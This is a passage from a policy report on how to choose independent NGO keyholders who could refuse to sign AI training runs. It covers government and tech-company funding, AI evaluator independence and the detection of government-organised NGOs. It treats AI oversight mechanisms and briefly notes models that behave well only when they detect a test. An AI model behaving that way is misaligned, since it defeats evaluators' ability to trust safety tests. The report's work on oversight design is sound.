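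Later work mostly supports Chaves and colleagues. *Fear the Government?*, a meta-analysis of 218 effect sizes from 38 studies, found a slight positive association between government funding and advocacy, which might also hold outside the United States. It concluded that funding is not a key predictor of how much advocacy an NGO does. Kim, Macindoe and Faulk (2025), in *How Revenue Sources Impact Nonprofit Advocacy*, sorted 19 forms of political engagement into three types and found that NGOs with a larger share of revenue from government did more of each type, including the adversarial one. Access to government money mattered more than the degree of reliance on it.

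The Norwegian evidence is similar. *Between Decorporatization and Contract-Based Governance* (2026) compares surveys of national voluntary organisations from 1983 and 2013, with 1,120 and 933 responses. Between the two surveys, the amount of public money an organisation received became more closely linked to its contact with public authorities. The share of its income that came from the state was less closely linked to contact, and that link changed less over time. This makes sense if the money mainly pays for staff who can write submissions and attend meetings.

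### What the research did not measure

Nearly all of these studies count how much advocacy NGOs do, but a gatekeeper wants to know whether an NGO would refuse its main funder the one time it mattered. An organisation can be very active politically without ever refusing its funder. Chaves and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know the content of the activity they counted, so a charity that lobbied for a bigger grant scored the same as one that attacked the government's policy.

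Some funders pay for advocacy because it helps them. *The Power of the Purse*, a dissertation at Emory University, argues that European Commission officials use operating grants to build support for the Commission's agenda, by funding NGOs that win over citizens and lobby national governments. Such an NGO would look active in any survey, but it might be the least likely to object if the Commission or an agency close to it wanted a cluster switched on. This may also explain why EU money does not reduce the lobbying recorded in the Transparency Register, though the register can't confirm it.

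The type of advocacy matters as well. *Fear the Government?* links public funding to greater use of insider methods, which generally means working through officials. That is sensible for most charities, but refusing to sign is about as far from it as an NGO can get, because a refusal is public and immediate and costs the other side money.

### Why results from democracies may not carry over

The studies come mainly from the United States and western Europe, where an NGO that loses a state grant usually loses only the grant. It can look for other donors, complain to the press and perhaps go to court. Where the state also controls registration, the police and what private donors dare to support, losing a grant can be the first of several losses. Chaves and colleagues cite an American case in which a researcher traced the passivity of some large Black churches in Chicago during the civil rights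 movement to the patronage of Mayor Richard Daley. Although these churches were formally in a democracy, Daley had a great deal of control over the money that reached them.

State money is also a less reliable warning sign in some countries than in others. In China, both privately founded NGOs and GONGOs have used government funding to provide public services (Li, Lo and Tang, *Nonprofit Policy Advocacy under Authoritarianism*). A high share of state money there could mean that the state created the organisation, or only that other funding is scarce.

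Even within democracies, a keyholder would lack one of the protections that Chaves and colleagues describe. A city that needs a charity to run its homeless shelters has reason to tolerate the charity's criticism, because replacing it is difficult. A government has no such reason to tolerate an inconvenient keyholder, because all it needs from the keyholder is a signature, which it may be happy to get from someone else.

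Friendly governments may also turn hostile. The Brussels Times' *Flemish core cabinet reaches agreement on socio-cultural subsidies* describes a preliminary deal on a fund of some €80 million for adult education and cultural groups in Flanders. Twelve organisations were to lose their money after poor evaluations. Two more, with left-leaning profiles, were to lose theirs despite positive evaluations from expert assessors, over alleged ties to organisations that condone violence. Whether or not the allegation is fair, the positive evaluations did not protect their grants, and a keyholder that stopped a national AI project could hardly expect better treatment. At EU level, JESC's *Funding of Civil Society Organisations (CSOs)* describes more than a year of hostility towards NGOs among some policymakers, which some journalists call a "war on NGOs".

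### When the money stops at once

The 2025 cuts to American foreign aid show how fast a government can withdraw funding. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in foreign development aid, and within days the State Department was telling organisations to stop work on existing grants. On 10 March Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, announced that the government was cancelling 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, which came to about 5,200 contracts.

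Catholic Relief Services, one of the largest American aid charities, got about half of its $1.5 billion budget from USAID. In February its managers began layoffs and warned staff that the organisation might shrink by as much as half that year. Johns Hopkins University, whose health programmes abroad relied heavily on the agency, announced in March that it would cut 1,975 jobs in 44 countries and 247 in the United States. Neither was small or badly run, but both had little time to find the money elsewhere. Even with more time, they would be unlikely to replace that much, since American non-profits get about three times as much from government as from foundations.

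The US cuts are good evidence that NGOs relying on state money are vulnerable, but poor evidence that the state punishes its critics, because the cuts hit critics and non-critics alike. A keyholder could also lose its funding through a change of policy that has nothing to do with AI.

The episode also suggests that a calculation of survival time shouldn't treat the remaining years of a signed multi-year grant as guaranteed income, because the American government cancelled signed awards by the thousand. Many recipients had also spent their own money first and claimed it back later, so the freeze left them waiting for payment for work they had already finished. A federal judge ordered the government to pay bills of nearly $2 billion, and in March the Supreme Court declined to block that order. A careful gatekeeper would leave unpaid claims on the departing funder out of the reserves and assume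 that its payments stop on the first day.

Most of the lost jobs, however, were in clinics, food distribution and other work that the grants paid for directly. Signing permits is much cheaper. In the worked budget, members pay $1 million a year. If the signing desk, with its staff, secure premises and lawyers, cost $600,000, the members could keep it open after every other funder had left. But the rest of the organisation would collapse, and its director would be under enormous pressure to prevent that. Putting the signing desk in a separate trust with its own endowment would help. Chaves and colleagues mention a non-profit that did something comparable, splitting into one body for advocacy and another to receive government contracts.

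These measures describe one organisation at a time, which is a problem when a scheme uses an m-of-n threshold. Three NGOs might each get 30 per cent of their income from the same aid agency and each pass a 50 per cent cap. If all three held keys, one funding decision could cripple them all at once. Thresholds rely on keyholders failing separately, so a gatekeeper has to compare funders across all the keyholders as well as check each one's accounts.

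### What a cap on state money does

A strict limit on government funding would do more to favour organisations with rich private donors than to protect a keyholder.

Under a rule that caps government funding at 30 per cent of revenue, the NGO in the worked budget fails because it gets 40 per cent from its ministry. A think tank funded entirely by one billionaire passes, although its concentration is 1 and a falling-out with that donor could close it. The limit would also be hard for ordinary NGOs to meet, because in developed countries they get on average about 48 per cent of their revenue from government.

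The failing NGO has two ways to comply. It can give back part of the grant, keeping at most $2.57 million of the ministry's $4 million, and lose about 14 per cent of its income. The AI-linked foundation's share then rises from 30 to 35 per cent, even though the foundation gives no more than before. Or the NGO can keep the whole grant and raise $3.33 million more from private sources. If the foundation is the only donor willing to give that much, its share rises to 47.5 per cent. In both cases, the rule makes the NGO less dependent on the ministry but more dependent on the foundation, which also has a stake in compute.

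Research gives an NGO little reason to expect other donors to replace a state grant it gives up. *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations* (Lu) pooled 637 effect sizes from 60 studies and found almost no correlation between government grants and private donations. *Government support and charitable donations*, another meta-analysis, reports that about two-thirds of earlier estimates were negative, meaning that private giving was lower where state support was higher. The two findings are compatible if most of the negative estimates are small, in which case the NGO could expect donors to replace a little of the grant at best.

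A cap would also favour some countries over others. Large private foundations are common in the United States and rare in most of the world. A keyholder from a poorer country would therefore typically have to choose between funding from its own government and funding from abroad, which some governments restrict or penalise by law.

The fairer rule is the same limit for every funder, public or private, with sources that one person or office controls counted together, but complying with it is expensive. To bring both the ministry and the AI-linked foundation down to 30 per cent, with $3 million from everyone else, the NGO would have to take only $2.25 million from each and shrink its budget from $10 million to $7.5 million. Those two would still supply 60 per cent of its income. Limiting them to half between them would cut the budget to $6 million, 40 per cent below its original level. Few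 boards would accept that voluntarily, and one that did would have to value holding the key above most of the NGO's other work.

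## Money from AI and technology companies

When an NGO replaces a government grant with private money, the new money often comes from a technology fortune. This hardly matters for a food bank, but a keyholder might have to refuse a signature to the company that fortune came from.

### Routes, and what the accounts show

Direct grants are the simplest route. In August 2026 OpenAI picked 14 projects on the effects of AI to share $1 million, plus up to $1 million more. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists the American Enterprise Institute, the Tax Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative among the recipients. The Nuclear Threat Initiative works on nuclear security, so someone might well suggest it as a key holder. An equal split of the first million would give each project about $71,000, which is unlikely to make a large think tank dependent on OpenAI.

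Large companies also give through their own foundations. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimated that politics may motivate 6.3 per cent of the charitable giving of large American companies. That amount is 2.5 times what company political action committees give to election campaigns in a year, and 35 per cent of spending on federal lobbying.

Founders and investors tend to give as private individuals or through separate charities. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, names everyone who gives it $70,000 or more. Its donor list, *Funders*, includes $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that mostly distributes the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Epoch discloses more than American law requires, but its list does not show what donors own, so readers would have to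 know about the Anthropic investment already.

METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, accepts no funding from AI companies but reports receiving "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. NGOs can buy this access, but it is expensive. Epoch's list includes a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving for computing alone.

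Companies also pay for evaluation work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had paid some private consultants to test its models and that the payment did not depend on their findings.

People also move between AI companies and NGOs. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and then directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites this as one example of how closely AI evaluators, their funders and the industry are connected.

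An outsider can see only part of this in the filings that American nonprofits make public.

| Route | What an outsider can see | What a gatekeeper would have to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grant | Total gifts received, without most donors' names | Every donor and amount |
| Company foundation | The grant, but in the foundation's tax return and not the NGO's | Which foundations have ties to AI companies |
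| Founder or investor | The grant, if it comes from a private foundation; often nothing if it comes through a donor-advised fund | The donor's shares in AI companies |
| Free compute or model access | Often nothing | Its market value, and the work that would end without it |
| Paid evaluation work | Fee income, usually added together by type | The contracts, including the terms on publication |
| Staff movement | Names of directors and senior staff | Past employers, remaining shares and job offers |

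Finding out whether an NGO has taken money from company foundations is laborious, because someone has to search the tax returns of every foundation that might have paid it. Chicago Booth, an American business school, reports that researchers found such grants "virtually undetectable" to citizens and civil servants who lack detailed data. A gatekeeper could avoid this work by making candidates declare everything in the right-hand column and removing any that leave something out.

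### Grantees who write to regulators

The studies of state money mostly measured how much NGOs lobbied. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examined what grantees wrote, which is closer to what a gatekeeper needs to know.

Before making a new rule, an American federal agency normally publishes a draft, gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment and has to consider the comments. Companies, charities and think tanks all comment. An official may reasonably give a company's argument more weight if a charity with no stake in the matter makes the same one. The researchers suspected that some of these charities did have a stake.

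The study covers most of the comments that agencies received between 2003 and 2016. It uses tax forms to identify donations made between 1995 and 2016 by foundations linked to S&P 500 and Fortune 500 companies. It then matches a company's comment on a rule with comments on the same rule from charities the company had recently supported.

Bertrand and colleagues found that a charity was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if that company had donated to it in the preceding year. They compared each pair with itself at other times (firm-grantee fixed effects), because companies fund charities that work on the same subjects. An oil company and an energy institute, for example, would often comment on the same rules without a donation. The increase is relative, so a pair with a 1 per cent chance of commenting together in an ordinary year would have a chance of about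 1.8 per cent after a gift. But companies have many grantees, and about 10 per cent of the average company's comments were accompanied by a comment on the same rule from a recent grantee.

Using text-similarity software, the researchers also found that comments from a company and its grantee resembled each other more than other pairs of comments on the same rule did. The resemblance was strongest in the year after a donation, even compared with the same pair's comments at other times. The researchers checked that the company and grantee were not using similar words to argue opposite sides.

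Agencies seem to have paid more attention to a company's comment when one of its recent grantees had also commented. Their discussion of the final rule was closer in language to that company's comment than to other companies' comments, and they were more likely to cite the company by name. The company did not necessarily get the rule it wanted.

This evidence doesn't establish why it happened. Charities may have changed their comments to please a donor, which Bertrand and colleagues call the "comments-for-sale" view. Or a company may have looked for charities that already agreed with it and given them the money to speak up, without asking them to change their views. The researchers accept that this second explanation could account for everything, but they doubt it, because companies would have to time their gifts to when a particular charity happened to agree with them more than usual, even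 within a narrow set of issues.

Individual cases are sometimes clearer. After a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation, the American Association of Pediatric Dentistry went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". In leaked documents about Monsanto's funding of advocates for its weedkiller Roundup, an executive advises "keeping Monsanto in the background so as not to harm the credibility" of the information. But these cases are known because they were scandals, so they don't show how common the practice is.

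An AI company that funds NGOs which already agree with it is nearly as worrying, when keyholders are being chosen, as one that changes an NGO's opinions. Suppose ten NGOs apply for a seat, and two of them sincerely believe that stopping a cluster is almost never justified. An AI company could fund those two for five years, until they had the best staff, the longest publication lists and the strongest applications. The seat would then go to an NGO that approves every request, although nobody had lied or taken a bribe. A gatekeeper who checked only whether donors had influenced an applicant's opinions would find nothing wrong.

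The study is limited as evidence about AI because it covers large companies in all industries, ends in 2016, and omits founders' private giving, which matters more in this field. Like the studies of state money, it measures advocacy rather than willingness to refuse a funder.

### Four cases from the technology industry

New America, a Washington think tank, had received more than $21 million from Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation since 1999, according to the New York Times. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who led its Open Markets programme, published a statement praising the European Union for fining Google €2.4 billion. The newspaper reported that Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased, and that Slaughter soon told Lynn the programme had to leave. Slaughter blamed Lynn's refusal to work openly with colleagues and denied that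 the content of the work was the reason. Google denied any role in the decision.

Whichever account is right, $21 million over 18 years averages about $1.2 million a year. An organisation can worry about a donor who provides much less than half its income, so a gatekeeper who checks only percentages could easily miss this kind of pressure. Lynn's group found other funding and continued as the independent Open Markets Institute. If New America had been a keyholder, the group's independence would have come too late, because New America would have kept the seat.

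The second case concerns a company's power over nonprofits that do not take its money. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit from Elon Musk, one of its founders, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for private messages about a California AI safety bill. The Midas Project, a small watchdog, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, former employees and congressional offices it had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

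OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that several groups had opposed the restructuring soon after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know who funded the groups and whether Musk was involved, and Kwon called the subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project said they had received no money from Musk.

Every gatekeeper will have to ask NGOs who funds them, and the question is fair. But a company could use the answer to put pressure on donors, and a small NGO has to pay a lawyer to help it respond even if it has nothing to hide. A gatekeeper that collects full donor lists should therefore publish the large gifts and keep the rest confidential.

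Critics of AI companies can also receive secret money. Public First Action supports political candidates who favour AI regulation, and Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to it in February 2026. Hashim, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, points to an article in which Veronica Irwin asks why the group does not disclose all its donors. The other donors have a legal right to stay anonymous. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, count such "dark money", along with charitable giving, among the more opaque ways companies influence politics. Companies in the same industry may want different rules, so a coalition that campaigns against one company's interests may be serving a rival.

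The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case for any written test. It is legally a nonprofit, no government founded it, and its stated mission is that advanced AI should benefit everyone. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, then worth around $130 billion, and the power to appoint the company's board, which had nearly the same members as its own.

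The OpenAI Foundation's power over OpenAI lets a charity restrain the company, as intended. Because the foundation already has this power, giving it a key to OpenAI's clusters would not add an independent check. A key to competitors' clusters would let it stop them while its OpenAI shares rose in value.

### The World Health Organization's test

The World Health Organization (WHO) has dealt for decades with charities financed by food, drug and tobacco companies. Under its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which its member states adopted in 2016, WHO treats an NGO as a private-sector body, whatever its legal form, if it judges that companies influence the NGO strongly enough. That influence may come through financing, a part in decision-making "or otherwise".

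The framework also counts business associations as private-sector bodies, along with any organisation that is not at "arm's length" from its commercial sponsors. An organisation is at arm's length if it takes no instructions from the company and the company neither influences its decisions nor reasonably appears to. An association of data-centre operators could satisfy the UN's clause on member funding but would count as a private-sector body under this framework. The OpenAI Foundation very probably would too.

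If an NGO takes company money but makes its decisions independently, WHO can still classify it as an NGO while applying some of the rules for companies. For instance, it can refuse the NGO's money for work on health standards. To judge whether an NGO is independent, WHO asks for information about its governance, income, funding sources and affiliations, and publishes much of it in a register.

The rule sets no numerical limit on company money, so two honest officials could reach different decisions about the same accounts. It is also lenient towards wealth that came from companies but now belongs to a foundation. In 2017 WHO admitted the Gates Foundation to official relations, its closest form of partnership, although health campaigners objected that the foundation's endowment included holdings in food and drink companies. WHO may have been right, since the foundation supports a great deal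 of useful health work. But with the same leniency in AI, a charity whose endowment consisted of Anthropic or Nvidia shares could hold a key.

A company can still talk to WHO, so an NGO reclassified as one loses only some privileges. The same NGO would be excluded from a keyholder seat, so it would fight a decision it believed wrong much harder.

### Would an AI evaluator pass?

The obvious candidates for a seat that signs individual training runs are the organisations that already test frontier models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Evaluators responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories. It asks that no frontier AI company own or govern an evaluator, and that evaluators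 have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, had trouble meeting these conditions. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic seems to agree that this is not ideal, since it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

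METR does much better on money. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, and according to *Why donate?* it bars donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder had earlier been open to such donations if they came from people below senior level and stayed under half of METR's funding.

The bar does not cover investors. METR's list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first big funding round. It also includes Schmidt Sciences, a charity co-founded by Eric Schmidt, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. METR's funding statement doesn't give the amounts, so outsiders can't use it to work out how much METR depends on any one supporter.

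Access is a bigger problem than money, because an evaluator needs the company's models, staff and records, and the company can withhold all of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that this affected how it ran the assessment. METR let companies drop out silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and it may be right to. But a signatory with the same concern for good relations would be slow to refuse the companies.

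Terms for evaluators improved in the autumn of 2026, after some argument. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems roughly equal to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

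METR also keeps the team separate from its other staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo Research, one of the partners, can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. Goodfire, another partner, reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI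 to buy it for more than $5 billion. Refusing was to its credit, but few tests of independence cover an offer that size.

Critics think the ties go beyond contracts. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, quoting METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre shared with staff from AI labs. Accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would usually have to withdraw. In a follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman finds similar gaps in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard doesn't address evaluators' fear of losing access next time.

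Under its test, WHO would probably still treat METR as an NGO, because companies neither fund it nor sit on its board. Free model use and discretionary access would count as influence under "or otherwise", so WHO might well take some precautions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a tougher standard in one respect, because it says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. An evaluator depends on a company operationally if the company can withdraw its access.

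A keyholder would have more bargaining power than an evaluator, though. Evaluators now need the companies more than the companies need them, but if a training run could not start without METR's signature, the company would have to supply whatever METR reasonably asked for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on companies' decisions, and a key would solve that problem.

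But the NGO would again fear losing access if it kept a second, voluntary relationship with the company. If it refused one run, it could lose the free tokens and internal data that the rest of its research needs. The scheme's rules would have to guarantee a keyholder's access so that the company could not withdraw it.

Even that would not protect against governments. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its newest models, and the company suspended both models for every customer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, cites this as proof that foreign users can lose a frontier model overnight. A European NGO that needed such a model to check a training run could have lost access the same way.

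### Experts without ties are scarce

A strict ban on industry ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier AI. Most of them learned the subject at the companies, work near people who did, or rely on donors who got rich from the industry. Under such a ban, the seat might go to a respected human rights lawyer or retired judge with no experience of AI training.

This is a serious objection. Anthropic asks evaluators to understand how a test can go wrong, for example because a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Even specialists find this difficult. A Stanford researcher who studies evaluations told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests of complex AI systems are becoming less accurate, and called the situation "a mess". A keyholder who could not follow the evidence would have to rely on the company's explanation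 of it, which is also a form of capture, even if the company gives the keyholder no money.

The objection is much weaker for a weekly permit, because the signer needs far less technical knowledge. A retired judge may also resist pressure better than a machine-learning researcher with friends at AI companies.

One option for individual training runs is for evaluators with some industry ties to examine the run and publish their advice, while an NGO without such ties decides whether to sign. This works only if the NGO sometimes disagrees with the advice, since otherwise the evaluators hold the key in practice. Advice from two evaluators with different funders would help, because the NGO would have to choose whenever they disagreed.

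Another answer is to ban current ties, as the AI Act does for its scientific panel, and to count past ties only for a limited time. A rule for keyholders could require two or three years away from the industry and the sale of all shares in AI companies. Past employment is not good evidence of loyalty. Mowshowitz recounts that former OpenAI safety researchers were among the critics of the company's November agreements.

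Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair payment for their work, as in established industries. METR refuses such payment and therefore relies on donors, some of whom have investments in AI. A compulsory fee on every large cluster, paid into a common fund that no single company could reduce, would pay NGOs without making them depend on the companies they check or on donors with AI investments. The fund would have to be generous, because the NGO would compete for staff with AI companies, whose salaries already make it hard for METR to recruit. If signatories had to promise not to join an AI company for two years after leaving, they would also give up the higher salary for that period.

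## Government-organised NGOs and how to detect them

A government that wants a friendly keyholder can found an NGO, choose its director and help it register, whereas a company usually has to find an existing NGO and pay it. The best-documented government-organised NGOs (GONGOs) are Chinese, because journalists and human rights groups have spent years examining the Chinese organisations that attend UN meetings in Geneva.

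### How a state makes and uses one

The founder is often a ministry or a party office. In 1981 the Chinese Communist Party's International Liaison Department, which builds relations with foreign political parties and gathers intelligence on them, set up the Chinese Association for International Understanding. The constitution of the China Foundation for Human Rights Development requires it to answer to the Party's Publicity Department and uphold the Party's leadership. *China's Efforts to Block Civil Society Access to the United Nations* (Viana David, 2025) describes both bodies. It was written for the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva NGO that helps activists work with the UN. The association has had UN consultative status since 2003. The UN's clause against government founders may not cover it, since a party department is not formally a governmental entity.

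Officials then take the senior posts. Until 2023 the association's president was also a vice-chairman of the standing committee of China's legislature. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found another NGO whose secretary-general was also human rights director of the Publicity Department, as a predecessor had been.

The next step is accreditation abroad. Since 2021 Chinese provincial and city governments have run seminars and step-by-step online tutorials on applying for UN consultative status, according to ICIJ, and the number of Chinese NGOs that hold it has almost doubled since 2018. Accredited NGOs can speak at the UN Human Rights Council. Viana David counted 13 requests to speak from Chinese GONGOs in 2018 and 289 in 2024. That year they gave about one in every 25 NGO statements. None of their statements criticised China's human rights record, and most praised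 the government.

Speaking time is limited, so every GONGO that gets a slot keeps another group out. In 2024, when the Council adopted the results of its regular review of China, 26 Chinese GONGOs applied for the ten NGO slots and five got one. AFP's *China deploys army of fake NGOs at UN to intimidate critics* reports that more than half of the NGOs with a slot were pro-government, perhaps because it also counts friendly organisations from other countries.

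A state can also cite GONGOs as evidence that it consulted civil society. China named 15 NGOs that it had consulted for its 2009 report to the UN on its human rights record, and 22 for the 2013 report. All of them were GONGOs, according to *Civil Society Participation in China's UPR* (2019), an analysis by the NGO Human Rights in China. A state with a GONGO among the keyholders could cite the GONGO's signature as proof that outsiders had approved a training run. The state would also learn what the other keyholders were planning. Activists in Geneva report that GONGO delegates photograph them and their laptop screens, and a Hong Kong activist told Viana David that GONGOs may pass activists' details to the authorities.

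### Who founded it, who pays and who commands

Most definitions of a GONGO start with who founded it. Hasmath, Hildebrandt and Hsu (2019), in *Conceptualizing Government-Organized Non-Governmental Organizations*, think scholars have paid too much attention to founding stories, which are often idealised and are a poor guide to what an organisation does today. They consider both an organisation's origin and the strength of its current ties to government, which can be economic, such as grants and contracts, or political, such as a compulsory government sponsor or officials on the board.

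| Type | Founder | Ties to government now | Example | Would a ban on government founders exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical GONGO | Government | Strong | Beijing NGO Association for International Exchanges | Yes |
| Spun-off GONGO | Government | Weak | March of Dimes | Yes |
| Government-influenced NGO | Private people | Strong | CARE UK | No |
| Grassroots NGO | Private people | Weak | Oxfam | No |

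The March of Dimes, an American health charity, began in Franklin Roosevelt's White House as a campaign against polio and later became independent. A rule excluding organisations founded by government would bar it permanently, but would admit a privately founded charity whose board a ministry had since taken over. Because ties to government can strengthen or weaken, a gatekeeper would have to recheck them periodically after awarding a seat.

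Hasmath and colleagues treat money and political control as two kinds of tie, but a keyholder scheme should treat political control as more serious than any level of government funding. CARE UK, an aid charity, got 46 per cent of its income from public sources in the year they examined, but paying for food aid doesn't let a government choose the charity's director. A director whom a ministry can dismiss will follow its wishes even if the ministry has never funded the NGO. ICIJ found twelve Chinese NGOs that let the Communist Party intervene in their decisions, which can include approving large donations and senior appointments.

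It also matters whether the organisation serves the state, the current government or a party. In a democracy, a GONGO may lose its patron at the next election. The Points of Light Foundation, founded under President George H. W. Bush, became independent after he lost office but stayed close to later Republican administrations. Germany has six political foundations, each linked to a party and subsidised by the state. If one of them held a key, it might sign everything while its party governed and become a demanding critic after the party lost an election, even though its staff and accounts had not changed.

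Many GONGOs do useful work. Governments often set them up to provide services that the state can't or won't provide itself. Hasmath and colleagues cite Azam, a Malaysian body that proved capable of protecting the environment and promoting sustainable development, although two of its three objectives served the government. Some GONGOs also have some autonomy. The China Youth Development Foundation, which has strong links to the Communist Youth League, has used its government connections to raise its standing with the people it serves.

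Hasmath and colleagues therefore find it unhelpful to argue about whether GONGOs are real NGOs. That is reasonable for research on development, but the question matters for a keyholder, which has to be able to refuse. GONGOs that disagree with officials usually press their case internally. Like the insider methods of state-funded charities, this prepares them poorly for refusing in public.

### The 106 Chinese NGOs at the UN

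In 2025 ICIJ and 42 media partners published *China Targets*, an investigation into how China pursues its critics abroad. For part of it, reporters tried to establish how many of the Chinese NGOs at the UN were GONGOs. They started with all 106 accredited organisations from the mainland, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, which the UN database lists under China.

ICIJ's *Inside China Targets* sets out the method. A group counted as a GONGO if it met at least one of three criteria:

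- A current government or party official held a leadership post, such as secretary or director.
- The Chinese state supplied more than half of its yearly funding after it gained UN status.
- Its representatives made pro-China statements at the UN.

The reporters checked the biographies of senior staff against party and government websites, media reports and other sources. They read organisations' websites in both English and Chinese, since the two versions sometimes gave different accounts, and looked up archived copies of pages that had since changed. They used financial statements and annual reports to examine funding. They also sorted hundreds of statements from 2018 to 2024, which ISHR had collected, by whether the speaker supported China, criticised it, criticised others or was neutral.

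ICIJ classified 59 of the 106 NGOs as GONGOs because each met at least one of its criteria. Officials helped lead 46 of the 59, ten got most of their money from the state, and 28 met at least two criteria.

ICIJ counted the China Society for Human Rights Studies, which appeared more than 300 times on the Council's speaker lists, as a GONGO because three of its top leaders held party positions and it had made pro-China statements. A representative of the society told ICIJ by phone, "We are simply an academic institution." China's embassy in Washington did not directly answer ICIJ's questions about the use of NGOs in Geneva. Its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, wrote that China had contributed constructively to global human rights governance.

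### How much each test catches

A gatekeeper might use only one of these criteria, so it matters how many of the 59 groups each would have caught. ICIJ's figures imply that the speech criterion would have caught between 31 and 41. If *a* groups met all three criteria, then 28 − *a* met exactly two and 31 met only one, which makes 31 + 2(28 − *a*) + 3*a* = 87 + *a* matches in total. Leadership and money account for 56 of these, so speech accounts for 31 + *a*. Only ten groups met the money criterion, so *a* is at most 10.

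| Test | GONGOs caught, out of 59 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State supplies most of the money | 10 | 17% |
| Pro-China statements at the UN | 31 to 41 | 53–69% |
| Current official in a leadership post | 46 | 78% |
| Either of the tests of money and leadership | 46 to 56 | 78–95% |

A rule against majority state funding would therefore have admitted 49 of the 59. Missing accounts may be part of the reason, because a group whose finances the reporters couldn't find could not be one of the ten, however much state money it took. If they had found usable accounts for only 20 groups, the rule would have caught half of those it could be applied to. So 17 per cent is the minimum share the rule would catch if all the accounts were available, and a fair estimate of what it catches when applicants don't have to disclose them.

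Even full accounts would not show much of a government's influence over an NGO. Hasmath and colleagues report that officials and government offices give "donations" to Chinese GONGOs under pressure from their superiors. The officials' gifts would look private in the accounts. Many GONGOs also want to raise more private money, and American foundations have given them a lot. A GONGO that raised enough from foreign donors would meet a limit on state funding even if a ministry still chose its director.

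Like the EU's ban on current AI employees, the leadership test misses people who have left their posts, because ICIJ counted only those who still held official positions. Reuters' *China uses intimidation tactics at U.N. to silence critics* (2015) included groups headed by retired officials, and identified at least 34 GONGOs among 47 accredited groups from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau, or 72 per cent. ICIJ's figure ten years later was 56 per cent, but the two counts used different definitions, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Chinese NGOs became more independent.

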